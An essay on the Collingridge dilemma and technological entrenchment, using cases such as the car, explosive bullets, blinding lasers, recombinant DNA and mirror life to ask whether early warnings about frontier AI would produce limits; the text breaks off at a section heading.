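# Do warnings work better before a technology is entrenched? The Collingridge dilemma and frontier AI

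## The Collingridge dilemma and how technologies become entrenched

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to control a technology. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms, but slow and expensive to change by the time the harms are plain. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Chesterman (2026) applies it to artificial intelligence (AI) in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on a book about the global governance of AI. He adds that a government that acts too soon can hold back innovation or drive it to a more permissive country.

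Collingridge's dilemma gives reasons both for and against expecting warnings to work better before a technology has an industry, users and military customers. His point about power favours early warnings, because little yet stands in the way of a limit. His point about knowledge counts against them, because those who give them cannot yet point to injured people or measured damage. Only past cases can settle whether early or late warnings are more likely to produce limits.

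A warning is a public or official claim that a technology will cause serious harm unless someone limits it. A limit is a ban, a moratorium, a cap or a binding rule that changes what developers or users do. A duty to disclose a safety plan or an accident, for example, is a weaker limit, because a firm can comply without changing anything else it does. A technology is at its early stage before anyone has used it, at its middle stage while it is in use but not widely, and at its late stage once it has been widely used for a sustained period. The stages depend on use rather than age, so a weapon that spends thirty years in a laboratory is still at its early stage.

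### Too little knowledge, then too little power

Collingridge began from two conditions for control: people must know what harm a technology is doing or is going to do, and they must still be able to alter it enough to prevent that harm. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) takes these conditions as the starting point for a philosophical critique. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In a technology's early stages, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant control, yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge's book, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

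Collingridge claimed that nobody can know enough early on to "warrant" controlling a technology. People may still suspect harm and warn about it at that stage, but if he is right, they will have a hard time persuading anyone.

Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908, he argued, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but could not have foreseen the polluted air, the lead in petrol, the drain on a non-renewable fuel or the effects on social life. Seventy years later these consequences were obvious, but changing the car had become very difficult.

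In 1908, British politicians' worries about cars included dust and road damage. That July, the MP Harold Cox asked a minister, John Burns, to consider prohibiting any vehicle that could travel faster than fifteen miles an hour on the level, arguing that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed road surfaces (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1908). Burns had told the House two years earlier that local bodies in Cheshire and elsewhere were sending him resolutions about the dust (Hansard 1906). Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions* reports that a Royal Commission saw better roads as part of the answer, because a well-built road of hard stone would give off far less dust than a poor one. These warnings therefore concerned a harm that better roads could reduce, and better roads also made cars more useful.

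By 1908 the car had already left the early stage. The United States had about 8,000 registered vehicles in 1900 and almost 500,000 in 1910. Collingridge's "early" therefore also includes the middle stage, and knowing enough to warn about something nobody has used yet is harder than his example suggests.

Edward Parson's law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) points out that knowledge of a technology's effects comes late because a young technology has no settled form. Its effects appear only as firms turn it into products, sell them at scale and fit them into economic life, and as people adjust their behaviour around them. Much of the harm consists of what people later choose to do. Collingridge concluded from this that those who decide about a new technology do so under ignorance, which is worse than risk. They cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone put probabilities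 on them as they could under risk.

Croy thinks this is overstated. Prediction comes in degrees, and Collingridge offered no test for when a technology is too new for people to foresee its consequences. The electric car was a new product in 1990, but anyone could have forecast its consequences far better than those of the petrol car in 1908, because roads, traffic and batteries were all familiar. Croy thinks people have partial knowledge of the consequences of many new technologies, perhaps most. This objection is serious, because if it holds, some early warnings rest on decent evidence, and we have to ask in each case how much people could have known.

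Most of Collingridge's cases are enormous engineering projects, where nobody can easily reverse a mistake, so the dilemma may well fit them better than it fits a pesticide or a laboratory technique. Parson names nuclear power, the main sources of air and water pollution, and the history of the car. Genus and Stirling, who also cover his later books, list system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Collingridge, Genus and James (1994) then turned to offshore oil in *Inflexibility in the development of North Sea oil*.

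### How entrenchment builds

A technology is entrenched when investment, users, linked technologies and organised interests make it hard to limit or replace. Entrenchment builds gradually, and these factors reinforce one another.

Entrenchment usually starts with sunk costs, which are costs a firm cannot recover by changing its mind, such as the money spent building a factory or power station. A firm will fight a limit harder after construction, when it would lose the plant it has built rather than abandon a proposal. Where nobody could tell in advance what correcting an error would cost, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake would waste less.

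Other technologies then grow up around the new one. Croy explains that Collingridge saw this as the core of entrenchment, because technologies come to depend on one another and changing one means changing many. The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), counts the gauge of British railways among choices that engineers made for sound reasons and later found hard to escape. A wider track would have needed new wagons as well as new rails, so the wagons already in use were reason enough to keep the narrow gauge.

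Users' habits entrench a technology in a similar way, but without visible expense. Before 1873 typewriters had various keyboards, most often in alphabetical order. That year Christopher Sholes found that the alphabetical layout made his machine jam, so he devised the QWERTY layout to keep the typing bars from colliding. The Remington company made about a thousand of these machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and teachers taught it to the next typists. August Dvorak's keyboard of 1932 was reportedly 35 per cent faster, yet Arthur found that only three of forty-five countries with Roman-alphabet languages had a standard alternative to QWERTY. Dvorak's advantage may have been smaller than reported, but a typist who has spent months learning one keyboard would still need a large gain to start again.

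Once a technology has investors and users, it also acquires people whose job is to protect it. Parson argues that one reason they tend to be better organised than their opponents is that an innovation's benefits are usually immediate and concrete and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread thinly over the public. A manufacturer facing a ban knows exactly what it stands to lose, but the people the ban would protect may not know that it would help them. Car makers, for example, shaped regulation and policy in their own favour, according to a review in Resilience of a history of the car.

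Organised interests resist control and also slow the learning that control depends on. Collingridge called this dogmatism, and Genus and Stirling describe how he thought it worked. Most money for expertise goes to one side, and official secrecy shields key facts from criticism. A few scientists can also come to dominate a field. He called this the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken threshold of safe exposure. Parson sets Collingridge's argument beside a related one that Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters made about fisheries in 1993: when the sustainable catch is uncertain, political pressure pushes estimates of it upwards. An entrenched industry can therefore keep a known suspicion from being accepted as fact for a long time, and even a late warning may meet the objection that there is not yet enough evidence.

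A military's dependence on a technology can establish it before a civilian market exists. The United States Navy adopted light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, for its submarines and spent heavily on developing them. When utilities began to want reactors, light water had a long head start, and by the time other designs were ready, it was entrenched. Light-water reactors now dominate the market completely, but in the first decade of civilian nuclear power no design dominated and gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to win, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

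A military customer also changes the argument over limits, because a state that relies on a weapon will ask what its rivals would do if it gave the weapon up, and evidence of harm does not settle that question. Collingridge listed competition between firms, states or regional blocs as a separate obstacle to control. Genus and Stirling explain that rivals who all believe a technology is the future compete to improve it and stop looking for alternatives.

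### The signs of an inflexible technology

Collingridge wanted to measure how hard a technology would be to correct. His measure was control cost, the cost of remedying a decision that proves mistaken. A mistake also does harm while it lasts, so the time it takes to notice and repair it matters too.

He found four signs that this cost would be high: a long lead time, large units, capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A plant that takes ten years to build may be obsolete or unwanted before anyone learns whether it works. Large units mean a few high-stakes decisions, whereas a system of many small units lets its owners try something else with the next one. Capital intensity means that most of the money is spent before there is evidence of whether the technology works. Specialised infrastructure is worth little for any other purpose, so abandoning the technology means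 abandoning the infrastructure as well. Genus and Stirling stress that the same features can make a technology cheap to run once it is working. Planners who pursue these economies of scale face slow and expensive correction if they are wrong.

These signs are visible early. Lead time and unit size are in the engineering plans, and Collingridge argued in a later book, *Critical Decision Making* (1982), that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world around it. This softens the dilemma a little, because people may not know early on what harm a technology will do, but they can often tell whether they would be able to back out. A warning could rest on that alone, although it would be unusual in not identifying who would be harmed.

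A technology can become entrenched without showing most of the four signs. A car is a small unit that takes little time to build, and a buyer can replace it within a few years. Only specialised infrastructure clearly applies to it. The car became entrenched mainly because its users built their lives around it, and signs drawn from power stations and space shuttles are a poor guide to that kind of entrenchment.

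Expectations can also entrench a technology, through what Collingridge called the hedging circle. In his example, electricity planners forecast generous growth in demand because they regard a shortage as the worst mistake they could make. They build large power stations to meet the forecast, and consumers use more electricity because it is plentiful. Each time this happens, the forecast looks correct and warnings against expansion look wrong, so the planners make the next forecast in the same way. Meanwhile, efficiency measures and small local generators seem risky because they might fail to meet demand that the power stations themselves helped to create.

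### Increasing returns, with numbers

Much of this entrenchment comes from what economists call increasing returns, where each adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next. Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns, which Pearson (2016) lists as scale, learning, adaptation and network effects. Longer production runs lower the cost of each unit, and experience improves the design. People also adapt their plans to the technology they expect to prevail, and a telephone is more useful to its owner when other people have one.

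In Arthur's model, two technologies compete for the same job. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Suppose a newcomer values A at 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, and B at 12, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B. If neither has any users, the newcomer chooses B. If A leads by 20 adopters, the two are worth the same, and if A leads by more, the newcomer chooses A despite B's higher starting value. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an explanatory page from the Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation, gives the general rule that the tipping point is the difference between the two starting values divided by the value each adopter adds, here (12 − 10) / 0.1 = 20.

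Arthur's explanation for how A could get ahead, even though B is worth more, is that the early adopters may have had different needs. He thought the most common case in real life is a technology that suits the conditions of its time, after which the conditions change. The change could be the discovery of a harm. Suppose 50 people with good reason to prefer A adopt it before the harm is discovered, and everyone who arrives afterwards has the values given above. A is now worth 15 to the next newcomer, while B, which has no users, is worth 12. The newcomer and everyone after therefore choose A, although B would have been worth 17 with 50 adopters. If people had discovered the harm after only 15 adoptions, A would have been worth 11.5 against 12 for B, and the market would have moved to B without any help.

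The same arithmetic can be used to calculate what delay costs. Suppose a government pays each newcomer who takes B just enough to make up the difference, until the two technologies are level and B no longer needs the subsidy.

| Adopters of A when the harm comes to light | Worth of A to the next newcomer | Worth of B | Newcomers the government must pay | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11.5 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
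| 50 | 15 | 12 | 30 | about 47 |
| 500 | 60 | 12 | 480 | about 11,500 |

With ten times as many adopters, the correction needs 16 times as many subsidised newcomers and costs nearly 250 times as much. This illustrates what Collingridge meant by "costly and slow". A payment of 1 to each newcomer would have no effect on a market with 50 adopters of A. Arthur argues more generally that small subsidies cannot bring back an excluded technology, while large ones can shift the whole market.

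In his main version of the model, half the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, by the same margin, and they arrive in random order. The lead changes at random until one technology is more than 20 adopters ahead, after which everyone chooses the leader. A's chance of taking the market is 50 per cent at the start and rises to about 74 per cent if it gets 10 ahead. Someone who knew every value in the model could confidently predict that one technology would win, but not which one. This makes forecasting difficult, which supports what Collingridge wrote about the early stages. It also means that a small push can affect the result a great deal at the start but has almost no effect later. Timing matters little where returns diminish, but Arthur wrote that it becomes "all-important" where they increase.

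Arthur thought petrol engines may have beaten steam engines in cars this way. Petrol gained its edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and their production runs widened its lead. In 1970 a NASA engineer concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. This is some evidence for Arthur's view, though it comes from a paper study of an engine that had not had seventy years of development.

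The model is an incomplete guide to warnings. It covers a choice between rival technologies, but a ban can work without making a rival more attractive. The numbers show why mild measures fail late and why a ban would then hurt, since each newcomer forced to take B in the case of 50 adopters would give up a benefit of 3. The model also leaves out firms' deliberate efforts to create lock-in. Silicon Valley had embraced increasing returns by the 1990s, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, which quotes Eric Schmidt, then at Sun Microsystems, crediting Arthur's ideas for the launch of the programming language Java. Some technologies also avoid lock-in. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, and Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to end up sharing the market.

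Increasing returns may apply to rules as well as machines. Pearson notes that the economist Douglass North extended the idea to institutions and the political scientist Paul Pierson extended it to politics. If they are right, a limit can become entrenched too, because it is harder to repeal once inspectors have jobs and firms have paid to comply. An early warning that produces even a modest rule might therefore achieve more than the rule's first effects suggest.

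### A tendency and not a law

Governments have controlled technologies after they became entrenched, so the strict reading of the Collingridge dilemma is wrong. On that reading, control is hopeless because by the time people know enough about a technology to act, it is too late. Parson observes that the United States and other industrial democracies have greatly reduced the environmental burdens they knew about and have limited many new ones. Governments made manufacturers clean up their cars, though only after letting millions of dirty ones onto the roads.

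Parson's explanation is that Collingridge tied both knowledge of a risk and the capacity to control it to the passage of time, with knowledge rising as control falls. Controlling a risk requires knowing what it is, which activities affect it and by what mechanism. It also requires a capacity for control that combines technical skill, administration, legal authority and political support. In Parson's account, knowledge and capacity vary from case to case for separate reasons, and he sorts risks into more and less manageable types accordingly.

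People can sometimes identify a technology's harms before it is widely used. Chemists already understand the pollutants that a brand-new fuel-burning engine gives off, so someone can warn about them before the first sale. In other cases, people live with a material for decades before anyone identifies how it does harm. Growth can also make a technology easier to control in some ways and harder in others. It creates defenders, but it also makes the damage harder to dismiss, and in the meantime engineers may find cheaper ways to reduce that damage. Parson thinks that, for these reasons, advocates of control often lose the first round or two over a familiar pollutant and win later.

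So we can learn little from how early a warning came unless we also know how good the evidence was and how much a limit would have cost at the time. A late warning may have succeeded because a cheap substitute had become available. The tension Collingridge described is still real, and Parson calls it widespread. Parson is optimistic, but he counts a pattern in which control lags behind and then catches up as a success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

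## The case for warning before a technology is in use

A limit on a technology that nobody uses yet takes very little from anyone. No company writes off a factory, no customer loses a product, and no army gives up a weapon its soldiers have trained with. Opponents can point only to benefits they hope for, and they may not know whether those benefits will go to them or to a rival. Once the technology has spread, the same limit takes away far more because of increasing returns.

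Waiting for proof that a technology is harmful also means waiting for people to get hurt, since their injuries are the proof. If a technology could do sudden or irreversible damage when it is first released, a warning before release may be the only useful one.

Much of the evidence comes from weapons, because states negotiate over them at conferences and produce dated treaties. Scholars use the term "ex ante regulation" for rules made before a weapon exists or before armies have used it widely. At a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic, a researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, described a project on the timing of such rules. The project compared six historical cases, some from before a weapon's first use in battle, some from its first limited use, and some from after long, widespread use. In an essay for the International Committee of the Red Cross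 (ICRC, 2019), Renic starts from Collingridge's dilemma and asks whether pre-emptive rules are necessary and whether campaigners can get them at all.

Rules made before a technology is in use are rare. The main examples are the ban on explosive bullets in 1868, the limits on bombing from the air that began in 1899, and the ban on blinding lasers in 1995. Countries have largely followed the rules on bullets and lasers, but the rules on bombing failed to protect cities in either world war. Comparing these cases can show how early rules come about and what they lead to, but not how often early warnings succeed, because the comparison leaves out warnings that never reached a treaty conference.

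Supporters of early law also claim, more boldly, that a rule can be worth having even if it seems to fail. Negotiators usually borrow principles and wording from older treaties, and once states have accepted that a weapon is subject to law, they seldom reverse that decision. On this view, we should judge an early rule both by its effect on the weapon it covered and by what later negotiators built on it. The danger is that no failure could count against this claim. To support it, we need a case where people at the time visibly used an early rule to win a later one, as they did with bullets.

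### Explosive and expanding bullets

The first exploding bullets were made to blow up ammunition wagons and detonated only when they struck something hard. By 1867 a newer version also exploded in soft material, including the human body, where gas and fragments of the casing caused agonising wounds. The Russian government said it would renounce the bullets if other states did, and in 1868 it called a conference in St Petersburg. The states attending agreed not to use explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes, which exempted artillery shells. Nineteen states joined the declaration, nearly all of them European.

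Russia's motives were probably mixed. It had suffered enormous casualties in the Crimean War, and it may also have wanted to stop its rivals from adopting the bullet on a large scale. Small arms had barely changed in the century before the 1840s but then changed very fast, so every government had reason to worry about what its neighbours would buy next. The bullet already existed and had some military use, but no major army depended on it yet.

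Even so, Britain, which relied on technology to make up for a small army, obtained a clause that applied the declaration only to wars between the states that had joined. This left Britain free to fire explosive bullets in its colonial wars. The first ban on a weapon before it was widely used therefore covered one type of bullet and, in practice, protected mostly European soldiers.

The declaration met its first real test thirty years later. Britain's new Lee–Enfield rifle made small wounds that often failed to kill or stop a man at once, so a factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded when it entered the body. The soft lead bullets of earlier decades had also flattened and spread on impact, as Finabel (2026), a European military research centre, points out. Armies had since moved to harder bullets, and Britain wanted to restore some of the old effect.

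In 1898, critics in Parliament suggested that the dum-dum bullet broke international law. The government correctly replied that the bullet did not explode, but it had more trouble answering the charge that Britain was ignoring the spirit of the 1868 St Petersburg declaration. At the Hague peace conference the following year, the British delegate Sir John Ardagh argued that the army needed the bullet against colonial opponents, who he claimed would keep charging after two or three wounds. The president of the commission considering the ban answered that its language was much the same as that of the declaration Britain had approved. The conference adopted the ban. By 1907 Britain had accepted it too, largely out of concern for its reputation and against the wishes of some officers.

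The dum-dum bullet had already reached the middle stage when the Hague conference met. A factory was making it, an army wanted it and a government was willing to defend it. The 1868 declaration gave the bullet's opponents an argument that Britain found embarrassing to resist, which is good evidence that an early rule can help to produce a later one.

However, rivalry may have decided the vote rather than precedent. The other powers liked the ban partly because they expected it to hurt only Britain, and British commentators said so at the time. The two explanations are compatible, since delegates who wanted the ban out of rivalry could use the declaration to make a respectable case for it. Rivalry can help early warnings more generally, because states that expect to fall behind in a new weapon have a reason to prohibit it. Britain, for example, refused to ratify the 1899 ban on dropping explosives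 from balloons, but supported renewing it in 1907, when aircraft seemed to threaten its naval supremacy.

### Blinding lasers and the urgency gap

Campaigners against a weapon that has not been used cannot point to anyone it has injured. This difficulty is sometimes called the urgency gap, and it is a political form of Collingridge's problem of knowledge. Officials can dismiss the harm as speculation, especially if they want the weapon. In 1899 the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan objected to a ban on gas shells partly because nobody could prove that an undeveloped shell was cruel. Renic has argued that weapons law sometimes needs a "shock", a practical demonstration of harm, but that campaigners who use shock carelessly can damage their own cause.

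In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland presented a draft resolution against blinding lasers at an international conference of the Red Cross. Armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and the two governments feared that someone would turn them on soldiers' eyes. They then raised the matter at the United Nations General Assembly. They made no progress at first, because most governments had not followed the research and regarded the weapon as science fiction. Others were not interested in a problem that nobody had shown to be pressing.

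The Red Cross held a series of expert meetings to gather evidence. It also supported a plan to add lasers to an existing treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 1994 it published a pamphlet called *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?* Laser weapons had no victims yet, but the comparison linked them to well-known victims, the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and to a weapon that most people already found repugnant.

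Besides having an analogy, the campaigners knew what blindness does to people without waiting for a laser to cause it. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published just before the treaty conference, noted that about half of those wounded in modern wars return to duty within fifty days, whereas a burned retina does not heal. Campaigners also pointed out that many states still executed criminals but none still blinded them as a punishment. Croy's objection to Collingridge applies well here because the new weapon's main harm was already familiar.

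In early 1995, two types of laser that could blind people were advertised for sale. The Chinese company Norinco showed a "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines and listed injuring eyesight among its main uses. The advertisements helped the campaign because ministries that had thought of blinding lasers as a distant prospect could now see that they were on the market.

The ban came at the very end of the technology's early stage or just after it, and it is uncertain whether the weapons had already been used. Human Rights Watch believed that no country had fielded them in significant numbers, but it also quoted an American military intelligence assessment that laser eye injuries had very probably occurred in the Iran–Iraq war.

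The United States had the most to lose. By some estimates it had spent more than $400 million on research and testing, and it had built prototypes of at least five laser weapons. It sent two of them, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but did not use them there. American military lawyers had concluded that blinding enemy soldiers on purpose was lawful. On 31 August 1995 the Pentagon approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted weapon that, according to the Army, could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet.

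The next day the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, reversed the department's position. He announced that the department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations for a ban. Senior officials told Human Rights Watch that this was a major change and that the department now considered blinding an unacceptable method of warfare.

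Human Rights Watch welcomed the statement but distrusted the words "unenhanced vision". The rifle-mounted laser was officially a weapon against optical equipment, but if it hit a soldier looking through binoculars or a gunsight, the lenses would focus the beam on the most sensitive part of the eye. A policy that protected only the unenhanced eye would let the Army keep the weapon. According to some later accounts, the Pentagon cancelled its research shortly before the conference, but that month Human Rights Watch thought officials had worded the policy to let every existing programme continue.

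States adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October 1995. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counts 110 ratifications as of July 2024. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, including an eye behind ordinary spectacles. States may still develop, make and store such weapons, although Human Rights Watch had asked for a ban on production. They may also use rangefinders, target designators and lasers that attack optical equipment, even if these incidentally blind someone. Lasers that only dazzle also remain lawful, though some eye specialists have doubted that anyone could build one that never did permanent damage.

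Human Rights Watch traced its case against lasers to the principle, first set out in the 1868 St Petersburg declaration, that weapons must not cause unnecessary suffering. American military lawyers had applied the same principle and found that blinding did not violate it. The principle did not settle the question, and the Pentagon changed its policy only after months of pressure from campaigners and members of Congress.

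The protocol came nine years after the Swedish and Swiss draft, and the decisive changes happened in the final year. This supports Renic's refinement, in *New Blog post*, of the general argument for acting early. He thinks the best chance of controlling a weapon comes at the moment of "viability", when a battle-ready version looks imminent. Governments do not believe warnings made before then, and much later the weapon has users who will defend it. Such a moment may be short, and the laser campaigners could use it because the Red Cross had already spent years collecting evidence and preparing the legal case.

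### Recombinant DNA: a pause that scientists later relaxed

The next case is recombinant DNA, a technique that university biologists developed in the early 1970s to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread, and he postponed the experiment.

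In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to hold off from giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have, and from inserting DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses. The moratorium was voluntary, and researchers appear to have kept to it.

In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk, while the most dangerous should still wait. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened strains of bacteria that would die outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines, which set four levels of physical containment and ruled out several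 kinds of experiment. The guidelines were binding for scientists funded by NIH but voluntary for companies.

The warning led to a pause within months and binding rules within two years, without any known injury. The scientists who gave the warning were also the people the rules would restrict, which made them hard to dismiss as alarmists. They had something to lose, but not yet much, because the technique was used in only a few laboratories and had produced nothing to sell. Commercial interest was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, and Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976.

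The limits then loosened as the industry grew. NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and further over the next few years. Around 1980 it began to let companies exceed a ten-litre cap on bacterial cultures that had hindered commercial production. By the time American regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982, most recombinant DNA experiments required little more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

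New evidence about safety probably explains more of this change than entrenchment does, although the rule seemed to give way as soon as it became expensive. In 1977 specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Experiments also showed that DNA from a tumour virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus alone. The first large relaxation of the rules came almost four years before the insulin reached patients. Interests did matter, because scientists lobbied hard in 1977 against bills in Congress that would have put the rules into law, but the new evidence supported their case.

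If evidence was the main reason for lifting the limits on recombinant DNA research, the case shows early control at its best. The temporary limits gave researchers time to find out how serious the danger was, and were easy to lift once they knew. The case is weaker evidence that early limits last. The danger turned out to be small, so nobody learned whether the limits would have survived if the experiments had proved both hazardous and profitable.

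### Mirror life

Fifty years after Asilomar, biologists are trying to stop the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things are built almost entirely from one form of each. DNA has right-handed sugars, and proteins have left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Antibodies might not work against it, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not recognise it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, crops and wild ecosystems with little to stop it.

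Decades earlier, a group of scientists writing in *Science* in 1992 had warned that mirror organisms would be built to resist attack from normal life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The warning seems to have had almost no effect. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes great enthusiasm for the idea in the years that followed, including a proposal by Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, in their book *Regenesis*, to use mirror life as a self-contained system for experiments and industry. They saw mirror organisms' inability to interact with other life as a safety feature, though it later looked dangerous. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that public funders in the European Union, the United States and China supported mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

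A second warning had much more success. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and more than thirty colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, alongside a long technical report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe. Some of them had been trying to build such organisms themselves. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the group included recipients of a $3 million grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 for designing and building mirror cells.

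Both warnings came before anyone had made a mirror organism, but the earlier one, in 1992, failed, even though a limit would have imposed almost no burden then. By 2024, researchers had built some of the necessary parts. That year's warning rested on a detailed analysis of immunity and ecology, and some of the scientists who gave it had wanted to build mirror cells. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but it shows that being early is not enough. It also fits Renic's point about viability, although experts still put the first mirror cell ten to thirty years away.

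Mirror life quickly drew official attention. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, a paper on detecting mirror organisms, records that the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting in January 2025 and that Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations that September. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the risks. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Tokyo where artificial-cell researchers discussed regulation. In a brief summarised by the United Nations University (UNU), the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for responsible policy well before mirror life becomes feasible.

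The British meeting faced the urgency gap. Its notes include the remark that "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". Demonstrating the harm would mean creating the organism, and by then it might be too late, so those who gave the warning had to argue from what biologists already knew about immune systems and predators. Even so, few scientists defended creating mirror life. A presentation hosted by the US National Academies quotes a report from a meeting held for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, where nobody argued that the benefits outweighed the risks.

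A binding rule followed in July 2026, nineteen months after the warning. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote extends this to creating mirror organisms. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal money immediately and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded work, but institutions that receive federal funds must report any such research each year. It also does not cover purely computational design, unless a foreign organisation that the government considers a security concern takes part.

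The warning was only partly responsible for this policy. The government wrote it mainly to end a long dispute over experiments with dangerous viruses, which had grown fiercer since the Covid-19 pandemic, and mirror life was a small addition. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports objections from microbiologists that concern infectious disease research in general. Mirror organisms probably would not appear in the policy without the 2024 warning, but the campaign was lucky that officials were already drafting a suitable rule.

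No government had outlawed mirror-life research as of September 2026, according to a *Science* article that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and some scientists consider a ban premature. Supporters of the warning argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint will not be enough if the technology becomes feasible, because it would be very hard to stop a determined person from using it.

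It is hard to decide where a limit should begin. Mirror versions of single molecules are fairly safe and may make good medicines because the body breaks them down more slowly. But research on them also brings a mirror cell closer, and laboratories have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The National Academies presentation says that nobody should fund or conduct research intended to establish "key enabling technologies" for mirror life. At a debate described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the Geneva foundation's adviser Gérard Escher preferred a few clear and narrow red lines. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, written by former biosecurity advisers to the US government, proposes questions that scientists should answer before any risky experiment, including whether it addresses a serious threat to humanity. The American policy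 is narrow. It names the finished organism, which no known group is trying to build, but not the research on mirror molecules that many laboratories are doing now.

### Were these limits too cheap to count?

A sceptic could reply that hardly anyone gave up anything. Britain kept explosive bullets for its colonial wars, the laser protocol still allowed weapons aimed at optical equipment, and nobody was still trying to build mirror life. If people accept limits only on things they do not want, then the results depended on how much people valued each technology and very little on when the warning came.

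But people may lose little from a limit on a technology for two different reasons. The technology may never have been worth much, or it may become valuable in time but have nobody who depends on it yet. An early warning can take advantage of the second situation, which ends as the technology spreads. To see how much acting early helped, we have to ask how much people would have lost if the same limit had come a few years later.

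The Army's August 1995 contract for rifle-mounted lasers was worth $16.8 million and covered fifty prototypes and some training units. The full programme would have cost $275 million and supplied about 2,500 weapons. The strict ban that Human Rights Watch wanted would have stopped the programme at its first order. Delay would clearly have made that ban harder to win. After full production, the Army would have had to give up fifty times as many weapons and retrain the units that carried them, and the manufacturer would have had a much larger business to defend. But lasers were also easy to give up because, as people inside the American programmes told Human Rights Watch, they would add little on a modern battlefield, and we can't separate the two effects in this case.

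Timing may have mattered more for mirror life. Its early supporters imagined an industry of mirror organisms that ordinary viruses could not infect. If that industry existed, a ban would threaten drug factories and the patients who relied on them, as well as research grants. We cannot know whether the industry would have been profitable, but the scientists who changed their minds in 2024 gave up work that they and a public funder had thought worthwhile.

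The dum-dum bullet is the hardest of these cases for the sceptic. Britain already had the bullets and a factory to make them, and it told the other powers that it believed the bullets worked. Yet it accepted the ban eight years after the conference adopted it, giving up a weapon it considered effective. An earlier limit, which had required states to give up much less, helped to bring about the ban.

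The exemptions still weaken the simplest version of the case for early warning. Opposition is weaker before a technology is in use, but it exists, and a single government with plans for a weapon can change the wording of a treaty. Britain did so in 1868. In September 1995, Human Rights Watch singled out the Pentagon's phrase about unenhanced vision as a loophole, and in October the phrase became part of the protocol.

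## The case that early warnings are ignored or speed development

Loopholes weaken some early limits, and others fail outright. The ban on dropping explosives from balloons expired just as aircraft were becoming useful, and Germany broke the ban on gas shells within months of going to war. A warning can even help create the danger, because a government persuaded that a new technology would decide a war may build it.

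### The balloon ban and the bomber

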